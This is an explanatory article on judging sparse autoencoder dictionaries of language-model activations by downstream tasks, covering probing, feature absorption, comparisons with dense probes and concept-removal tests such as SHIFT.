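# Judging decompositions of neural network activations by downstream tasks

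## What it means to judge a decomposition by its use

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic. Training on data, rather than a programmer, determines its numerical settings. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks produce their outputs, and they want to know what these numbers represent.

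A common way to decompose a network's activations is to write each one as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed set, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing, such as Arabic script or the profession of nurse. Many dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well, and nobody has a list of the true units to check them against. Researchers have therefore begun to judge dictionaries by how useful they are for downstream tasks, such as finding a concept in a text, removing it from the network's computation, or changing the output in a chosen way.

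### Why single neurons make poor units

In some layers, each entry of the activation is the output of a single neuron, so the network already has one decomposition, into neurons. Many neurons are hard to describe, however, because they respond to unrelated kinds of input. These neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

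The main proposed cause is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This is possible because two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√D, so in 768 dimensions they are nearly perpendicular. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) fitted 16,384 artificial feature directions into 768 dimensions, and the average direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. These small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active on any one token. But a neuron is a single axis of the space, so it responds in part to many different features.

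Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. A network has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token with certainty when A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two unrelated features.

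### How a sparse autoencoder writes an activation

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, then an activation x is approximately

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each d_i is a direction of length one, f_i(x) is the strength with which it is present, and b is a constant offset. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights can rebuild the same x, so the equation alone settles nothing. The extra demand that almost all the weights be zero is what narrows the choice.

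A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the directions and the rule for the weights together. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row of the matrix W_E, adds a bias that acts as a threshold, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The result, h, contains one number per latent. A latent is a dictionary entry together with the rule for its strength. The decoder multiplies each number by the matching column of W_D, which is that latent's direction, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss penalises the squared distance between x and x̂, and the second penalises the sum of the strengths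 in h. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Training also keeps the columns of W_D at a fixed length, because otherwise halving h and doubling the columns would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on a token, low. A count has no useful gradient for training, so the basic SAE penalises the sum of the latents' strengths instead. This penalty also pulls every active latent toward zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this by keeping only the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero, which lets the experimenter choose L0 directly.

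One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined is an example of success. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their network's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they set the latent to zero, the network predicted Arabic text less well. No single neuron matched the latent. The neuron whose activity correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

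### Reconstruction in place of an answer key

A reconstruction can be close to x in distance and still lose something the network needs. Experimenters therefore also run the network, swap x for x̂ at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish. Let H_orig be the network's ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is its average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Let H* be the loss after the swap and H_0 the loss when zeros replace x. The loss-recovered score is

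$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A score of 1 means that the swap did not raise the loss, and 0 means that it raised the loss as much as setting the activation to zero. If H_orig = 3.0, H* = 3.2 and H_0 = 12.0, the score is 0.98, mostly because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with an SAE of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

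Even a perfect score would not settle whether the latents are the network's own units. People can grade an image classifier against human-written labels, but they have no such answer key for a language model's intermediate concepts, because training produced those concepts, if it produced any. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points to artificial exceptions, in which researchers compile a known program into a network's weights or train a network to follow an explanation fixed in advance. It is also unclear whether an answer key exists even in principle. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. However, they found a close match for the Arabic-script latent, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second network trained from a different random start, and they counted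 this in favour of the features.

The same team looked for a single number to guide their work but found none that satisfied them. They tried the total information in the SAE's code and its errors, but codes with hundreds of active latents could score better than much sparser ones, and the scores did not match how interpretable the latents seemed. So they combined several signs: reading latents by eye, counting how often latents fire, measuring reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy models with known answers. Most later work on SAE designs relied on comparing how well the designs reconstruct activations at a given L0. This comparison needs no labels, takes little compute, and follows directly from the training loss. It also had some success, since dictionaries trained this way contain many latents that people can interpret.

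However, an SAE can get the best possible scores for sparsity and reconstruction and still explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues imagine one with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It has a direction for every possible activation, so it reconstructs each one perfectly with a single active latent. It is a lookup table in which each latent means only "this activation". Gao and colleagues had made the same observation in 2024 and took it as a reason to measure whether latents are useful for applications.

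Finite dictionaries have this problem too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six latents needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Both reconstruct everything, but the larger one scores better on sparsity even though it hides the fact that colour and shape are separate.

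Reconstruction still has some value as a test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), whose method decomposes a network's weights rather than its activations, argues that if a method has found the right mechanisms, running only those mechanisms should roughly reproduce the network's behaviour. Failing this test therefore counts against a decomposition, but passing it is not enough to show that the decomposition is right. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that even good reconstruction and interpretable latents together do not guarantee that a dictionary will be useful for a task.

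### SAEBench and the turn to tasks

Downstream tasks can reveal flaws that reconstruction error does not. For example, the infinite dictionary fails if the task is to detect French text using five latents, because activations from French text are spread over infinitely many latents. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first announced SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs, they argued for downstream tasks as "a robust signal of usefulness". The full version has eight metrics grouped under four capabilities.

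| Capability | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a concept from a few latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far a concept's main latents fall silent where more specific latents cover for them |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a written description |
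| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How much predictive performance survives the swap of x for x̂ |
| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Feature disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether zeroing latents frees a classifier from a misleading cue, such as gender |
| Feature disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether zeroing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier |
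| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a city or person and leaves the others |

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and ran these tests on them. The SAEs cover seven designs and three sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and they decompose a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, two small open language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls the suite the de facto standard but judges two of its metrics unfit for evaluating SAEs. Some entries in the table are not tasks that anyone needs done. Loss recovered is the old proxy, and Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. They do not combine the eight scores into one, because users want different things from an SAE and any weighting would be arbitrary.

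### Adequate for what, and compared with what

If there is no overall score, anyone who claims that a dictionary is good needs to say what it is good for. In philosophy of science, *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) defines a tool as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use covers who the users are, their method and their circumstances. Accuracy is a relation between a model and the thing it represents, while adequacy also depends on the user, method, circumstances and goal. A very accurate set of equations can therefore be inadequate for explaining something to people who cannot see the explanation in them.

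Applied to dictionaries, the idea needs five things besides the dictionary D itself:

- a task t, with a score and a passing mark;
- a model m and one of its layers ℓ;
- a selection procedure s, the rule that picks which latents stand for the concept;
- a budget k, the largest number of latents that s may pick;
- a set A of alternatives, such as other dictionaries or a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on labelled activations.

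D has task-relative adequacy for t, given m, ℓ, s, k and A, if someone who applies s to D at layer ℓ of m, using at most k latents, is very likely to reach the passing mark and to do at least as well as they would with the best method in A. A single lucky run doesn't meet this standard. A user who would accept a slightly lower score for some other advantage can include that tolerance in the comparison.

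A change in any of these can reverse the judgment. The budget matters even for the Arabic-script latent, which did not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-". Another latent fired on exactly those instances, so a detector with k = 2 can catch cases that a detector with k = 1 misses. The choice of alternatives matters at least as much. In SAEBench's probing test, a few SAE latents clearly outperform the same number of raw entries of the activation. But SAEs tend to do worse than a probe with access to the whole activation, a result that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat as established.

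The effect of how latents are selected is easier to overlook. RAVEL picked latents with a linear probe, whereas SAEBench trains a mask over the latents to optimise both parts of the RAVEL score. A dictionary may therefore pass partly because of the mask, and the result doesn't show how it would perform with a cruder selection rule. Results can also depend on the model. One SAE design that did especially well at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B showed no such advantage in Pythia-160M. Different tasks can also call for different dictionaries, since a low L0 often helps people understand the latents, while RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0.

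### Three readings of the same score

Suppose one latent picks out French text with 95% accuracy. We could treat this result as evidence that the decomposition is correct, as all we mean by a "good decomposition", or as a guide to choosing a tool.

The score can be read as evidence of whether the dictionary contains the units that the network itself uses. If French is one of those units, a correct dictionary should have a latent that detects it. This inference is only as strong as the assumption that a dictionary with the wrong units would have scored worse. It also assumes that French is a unit for the network and not a human category that the network assembles from several units. Chanin raises this possibility with the concept "is the letter L", which a network might represent as "capital L or lowercase l". The correct dictionary would then do badly if only one latent were allowed. Psychologists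 have long faced this gap between a score and what it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl stated in 1955 that a test needs separate validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of some quality that is not "operationally defined", and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies this rule to AI.

On one view, the score defines what makes a decomposition good, so there is no further question about whether its latents match anything in the network. No test can then be wrong, and two tests that rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders define different kinds of goodness. Chanin's audit makes sense only if this view is wrong, since one of its criteria is that a metric should rise as dictionaries get closer to the known features of artificial data.

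For someone choosing a tool, 95% is a reason to use the latent as a filter for French, provided that the texts to be filtered resemble those in the test and no method that needs fewer resources does better. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size in the same way. They argue that no size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and they advise researchers to try several and keep the one that suits the task, which researchers can do without any belief about the network's own units.

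*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account in which validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. Broader inferences need more support, so the French score could be enough to justify choosing a filter while giving only weak evidence that the network has a unit for French. SAE researchers do not always say which inference they intend. Karvonen and colleagues describe the ideal SAE as one whose units faithfully represent the network's internal state, which suggests that they want evidence of a correct decomposition. They also ask for tests of the properties that practitioners care about, which suggests that they want a useful tool. If no correct decomposition exists, their scores cannot be evidence that an SAE has found one, but they can still help someone choose a dictionary.

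## Detecting a named concept with a few latents

Someone who wants to filter French texts can check whether a dictionary has latents that mark them. The usual test is k-sparse probing. A researcher chooses the k latents that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test using neurons rather than latents, and probed seven language models for more than 100 properties of text.

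### How k-sparse probing works

The test needs texts that people have labelled as having the concept or not. It then has five steps:

1. Run each text through the language model, take every token's activation at one layer, and compute the strength of every latent.
2. Average each latent's strength over the tokens of a text, so that the text has one number per latent. This step is called pooling.
3. For each latent i, compare its mean pooled strength on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Rank the latents by the absolute difference Δ_i and keep the top k.
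4. Train a logistic classifier on those k numbers.
5. Score the classifier on texts that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

In symbols, with z for the pooled strengths, w for the classifier's weights and c for its offset:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-}\right| \qquad\qquad P(\text{concept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + c)}}$$

Here is an invented example with six training texts and three latents. Latent A responds to common French words, B to French street names and C to punctuation. Text 3 is a list of addresses in Lyon.

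| Text | French? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | yes | 1.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | no | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | no | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Difference in means | | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With k = 1 the rule picks A. The classifier's threshold falls between 0.2 and 1.6, so it classifies every text correctly except the list of addresses. Suppose we then run it on ten new texts, five of them French, and it flags four of the French ones and nothing else. Its accuracy is 0.9. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are French, is 1. Its recall, the share of French texts that it flags, is 0.8. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.89.

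Precision and recall help explain a classifier's mistakes. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high precision with low recall may mean that the chosen units represent something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns when the concept is French text. Low precision with high recall suggests that they represent something broader, or several unrelated things. The results also depend on the negative examples. If a dataset for "politician" contains only politicians' names and random words, a latent for people's names will seem to detect politicians.

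With k = 2, the rule adds C to A, because punctuation is strong everywhere and its means happen to differ by 0.6. A and B together would separate the six texts perfectly, but no threshold on a weighted sum of A and C can. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10¹⁹ sets of five. One alternative is to train a classifier on all the units with a penalty on the sizes of its weights, and keep the k units with the largest weights. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared this method with the difference in means on neurons, using concepts that tend to occur together. The penalised classifier chose better at low k, but the difference in means generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. A low score can therefore result from the selection procedure rather than the dictionary.

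### SAEBench's probing scores

Karvonen and colleagues built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The classifier has to recognise the profession in a biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a file, or the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. They ran the classifier with k set to 1, 2 and 5 and concentrated on k = 1, because a concept is easiest for people to find when a single latent represents it.

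Every SAE beat the raw entries of Gemma-2-2B's activation, which scored 0.65. This baseline is easy to beat because the activations come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues point out that nothing in the residual stream's design ties a concept to a single entry, whereas each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function and so is more likely to mean something by itself.

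The SAEs were much harder to tell apart, because their scores fell in a narrow range whatever their design, size or L0. For one SAE on the same layer, Chanin measured an average score of 0.722 with one latent (k = 1) and 0.852 with five. He estimated that the scores of single runs at k = 1 must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Large SAEs of the basic ReLU design with an L0 above 200 had the best scores at k = 1, although that design was the worst at preserving the language model's predictions.

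### Feature absorption

A latent can score well on a probing test and still consistently miss some cases of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, because those labels are unambiguous. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" identified such words with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", even though the language model can spell the word and a linear probe at the same layer detected its first letter.

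Another latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does on its own words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because a specific latent has absorbed part of a more general one.

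Training for sparsity encourages absorption, as a small calculation shows. Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the word "short". The activation on the token "short" is s + w.

- A dictionary with latents s and w needs both, each at strength 1. Two latents are active and the strengths add up to 2.
- A dictionary with latents s and (s + w)/√2 needs only the second, at strength √2. One latent is active and the penalty falls to about 1.41.

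Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, and both use a single latent for the S component of other words. In the second dictionary, the s latent must be 0 on "short", which an encoder can achieve by computing ReLU(s·x − w·x). This equals 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Training therefore favours a latent for "starts with S, except 'short'". This depends on a hierarchy between the features, in which w occurs only with s. Otherwise, the second dictionary could not rebuild the activation with so few active latents.

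Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned a latent for the general feature that didn't fire when the specific one was present, and a latent for the specific feature that contained both directions. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0, but none matched the linear probe.

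SAEBench measures absorption on words that a linear probe classifies correctly. Let p be the probe's direction for a letter, with length one. The main latents are the ones that k-sparse probing picks for the letter. A second or third latent joins them only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that a harmless split into capital and lowercase letters does not count as absorption. Each active latent contributes f_i d_i·p, its strength times the part of its direction that lies along p. If the main latents account for less of the letter direction than the activation contains, and other latents add to it, the score for that word is

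$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

If the main latents contribute nothing and another latent contributes 2, the score is 1. If the main latents contribute 1.5 and others 0.5, the score is 0.25. Words that do not meet the conditions score 0. SAEBench averages over words and reports one minus the result, so higher is better. At SAEBench's default settings, any other latent that points even slightly towards p counts as absorbing, so small chance overlaps also raise a word's score.

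Probing accuracy can hide absorption. A latent that never fires wrongly but misses 5% of S-words would still score 97.5% on a test with equal numbers of S-words and other words. Pooling hides more, because a French latent that is silent on certain words will still mark most French texts. Raising k can also hide absorption, since adding the "short" latent to the classifier corrects the mistake even though the first latent still misses the word. The absorption score shows that other latents carry the missing information. Someone who monitors a network for deception, for example, through a single latent would miss the same kinds of case every time.

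In SAEBench, larger dictionaries had more absorption in every design, but only slightly more in Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. This encourages the smallest dictionary to keep general concepts whole.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

People can also detect a concept with a linear probe on the whole activation, often called a dense probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAEs offer anything that such probes don't. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects such as which sport an athlete plays and whether one sentence follows from another, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They took latents from each text's last token, chose 16 or 128 by difference in means, and trained a logistic classifier on them. They compared this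 with logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard methods, including a small neural network.

They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For most comparisons, they simulated a practitioner who picks the best of several methods on validation data and then uses it on test data, which avoids choosing an SAE by its test score. They ran this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. The difference shows how much SAE probes help someone who already has good tools.

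With plentiful, balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, and had predicted that SAEs would help when data are poor. If latents match real concepts, a classifier that can use only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They tested the prediction in four ways:

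- With scarce data, between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no average improvement.
- With unbalanced classes, where between 5% and 95% of examples were positive, it brought none either.
- With label noise, where they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, an SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression. They compared the two directly, because noisy validation data cannot guide a choice of method.
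- With shifted data, where the test texts came from a different source or language than the training texts, logistic regression generalised better on average across eight datasets.

The experiments with scarce, unbalanced and noisy data gave the same result on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

One failure on shifted data involved a single latent that recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed this limitation. Dropping latents that a language model judged irrelevant to the task raised the AUC by only 0.024, so accidental patterns were not the main problem.

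The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology dataset when they took each latent's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets with last-token probes, and on 19.6% when they took the maximum over tokens. They then let the baseline use every token too, with a learned weight for each, and the share fell to 8.7%.

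The most favourable case for SAEs came from faulty labels. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent often fired on plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the vote far more often than logistic regression did. This comparison favours the latent, because logistic regression was trained on the faulty labels and was bound to do poorly on those sentences. Over all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate. The researchers had also found the same kind of labelling error using logistic regression.

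### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Detection matters most in cases such as a user asking a chatbot for help with something dangerous. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported training probes to detect such requests, using 4,046 harmful and innocent prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals, and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making prompts innocent that the probes had not seen.

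The team expected a dense probe to win on familiar prompts, because training fits it to the labels. On unfamiliar prompts they expected a few good latents to do better, for the same reason that Kantamneni and colleagues had given. The results contradicted this:

| Method | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Below the dense probe, though close in some cases |
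| About 20 latents | Near-perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. How the latents were chosen made little difference. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activation, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the second difference to 0.039.

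The team then decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs in favour of other work, such as studying how models differ before and after further training. They said the probing result alone would not have been enough, and also cited the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, failures in removing knowledge from models, and AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, tasks where they win should not be so hard to find. They still expected SAEs to help in exploring unexplained behaviour, and were not giving them up altogether. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, its lead authors likewise distinguished SAEs "in their current form" from future ones that might be more useful.

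### What a dense probe's win shows about a dictionary

The usual defence of the dictionaries against these results is that the comparison is unfair, because the probe is trained on the label while the dictionary learns without labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives this defence for a network that processes data from a particle detector. A linear probe predicts the size of the error in an estimate of a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passes the paper's tests for this quantity. According to the paper, a probe is meant to predict a concept as accurately as possible, while an SAE is meant to produce separate features that people can identify and test.

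This defence is only partly right. A k-sparse probe also uses the labels, first to choose its latents and then to weight them. And a basic SAE's encoder decides whether a latent is active the way a linear probe classifies an input, by comparing a weighted sum to a threshold. So whenever a linear probe detects a concept well, a latent could detect it equally well. The probe's better performance shows that this dictionary has no such latent. As with the French latent, this counts against the dictionary as a decomposition only if the concept is one of the network's own units.

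Researchers can check the inference on artificial data, where they know the true units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes to detect the features they had built into their data, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. Each target is a true unit by construction, and the probes' scores show that a linear rule can detect it. The shortfall is therefore a fault in the SAEs' dictionaries, even though training without labels explains why the SAEs did not find the right rule.

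Nobody knows whether "harmful intent" is a unit of Gemma 2. Smith and colleagues thought it might be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. They said it might also be a simple combination of concepts that their SAEs had learned badly or missed, and guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Kantamneni and colleagues warned that even the network's true units might give a classifier only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

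The probe on the SAE's reconstruction is better evidence here because it removes the unfairness. Both probes are trained on the same labels and can use every entry of their input. The only difference is that one takes the original activation as input and the other takes the SAE's reconstruction of it. The drop of 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts therefore suggests that the SAE lost something useful for recognising harmful requests, whether or not harmful intent is a unit.

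Comparing dictionaries with one another also avoids the problem, since none of them is trained on the labels, and researchers now use the 113 tasks this way. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ran them on a new method whose dictionaries vary less between training runs, to check that this consistency did not make concepts harder to detect with one or five latents. The new method came close to the strongest SAEs and beat them in several settings. But such small differences are weak evidence of which dictionary is closer to the truth, especially since baselines with random features match trained SAEs on sparse probing, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin cites.

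This defence is irrelevant if the aim is detection. Someone who needs to catch harmful requests wants the method that catches the most with the fewest false alarms, whether or not it used labels, and they need labels anyway to choose the latents. Under task-relative adequacy, the dense probe therefore belongs among the alternatives, and the SAEs that Smith and colleagues tested are inadequate for this task unless the user values something besides accuracy.

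A user with no labels can search the written descriptions of latents for the concept, but these descriptions can mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected texts about Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Latents also make it easier to see what a classifier is responding to, since many come with descriptions and people can examine each latent in a probe separately. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues could learn much the same about a dense probe by running it over millions of tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly.

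Smith and colleagues did benefit from inspecting latents. Early in their project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have told the sets apart by detecting question marks. They corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, so the dense probe that beat the SAEs was trained on the corrected data.

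## Removing a concept and sparing the others

A latent can detect a concept well and still represent only part of it. For example, because of feature absorption, setting the "starts with S" latent to zero would not remove the information that "short" starts with S. Setting a latent to zero also removes anything else it contributes to the computation.

Removing one concept and sparing the others requires a small group of latents that holds all of that concept and nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues call these two requirements completeness and isolation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) describes the ideal result for a classifier, in which erasing concept c changes the model's prediction on every input it previously labeled c and on no other input.

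### What ablation does to an activation

Suppose L is the set of latents to remove. SAEBench typically sets them to zero, decodes the rest, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The edited activation is then

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

so only the chosen latents' contributions disappear. Any trace of the concept in the reconstruction error stays, which is one way for a removal to be incomplete.

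Zeroing latents is a stricter test than steering with them. When a concept is spread over many latents, pushing one or two important ones to extreme values may still change the model's behaviour, whereas if only a few are zeroed, the rest still represent the concept. But zeroing a unit can also affect other concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* found that the same unit often responds to several concepts, at strengths that partly overlap. It proposes damping a unit heavily at strengths that only the target concept produces, and lightly at strengths that other concepts also produce.

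### SHIFT: cleaning up a biased classifier

The removal tests in SAEBench go back to a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, named SHIFT, for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming. It deals with a classifier that relies on the wrong signal when no labelled data can separate the wrong signal from the right one. They used short professional biographies and trained a linear classifier, on activations from the small model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising either profession or gender. SHIFT then has four steps:

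1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's output. There were 67, from SAEs at many places in the network.
2. Have a person read each latent's top examples and judge whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, such as latents that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

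They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignored gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
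| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The fall in the gender column from 87.4% to 54.0% means that the removal was nearly complete for this classifier. The choice of dictionary also mattered. Marks and colleagues gave up on running SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, and even removing neurons chosen using labels left much of the gender signal in place. SHIFT used no gender labels, yet it did better on the worst group than removing the 55 latents chosen with them.

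### Spurious correlation removal

SHIFT needs a person to read latents, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, and also tried a version with no judge at all. The scores before and after the judge filtered the latents had a correlation of 0.81. SAEBench uses a version without a judge, spurious correlation removal (SCR), which works as follows:

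1. Train a linear probe to separate male professors from female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and use it to score every latent.
3. Set the n latents with the largest absolute scores to zero.
4. Test the first probe on balanced data, where half of the professors are women and half of the nurses are men.

The score in step 2 measures how much a latent contributes to the gender probe's decision. If w is the probe's weight vector, latent i gets

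$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where the two averages are the latent's mean strength on biographies of one gender and of the other. Suppose d_i·w is 0.5 and the latent averages 2.0 for women and 0.2 for men. Its score is 0.9, which is exactly how much it adds to the gap between the probe's average outputs for the two groups. A latent that averages 3.0 for both scores zero, however strongly it fires.

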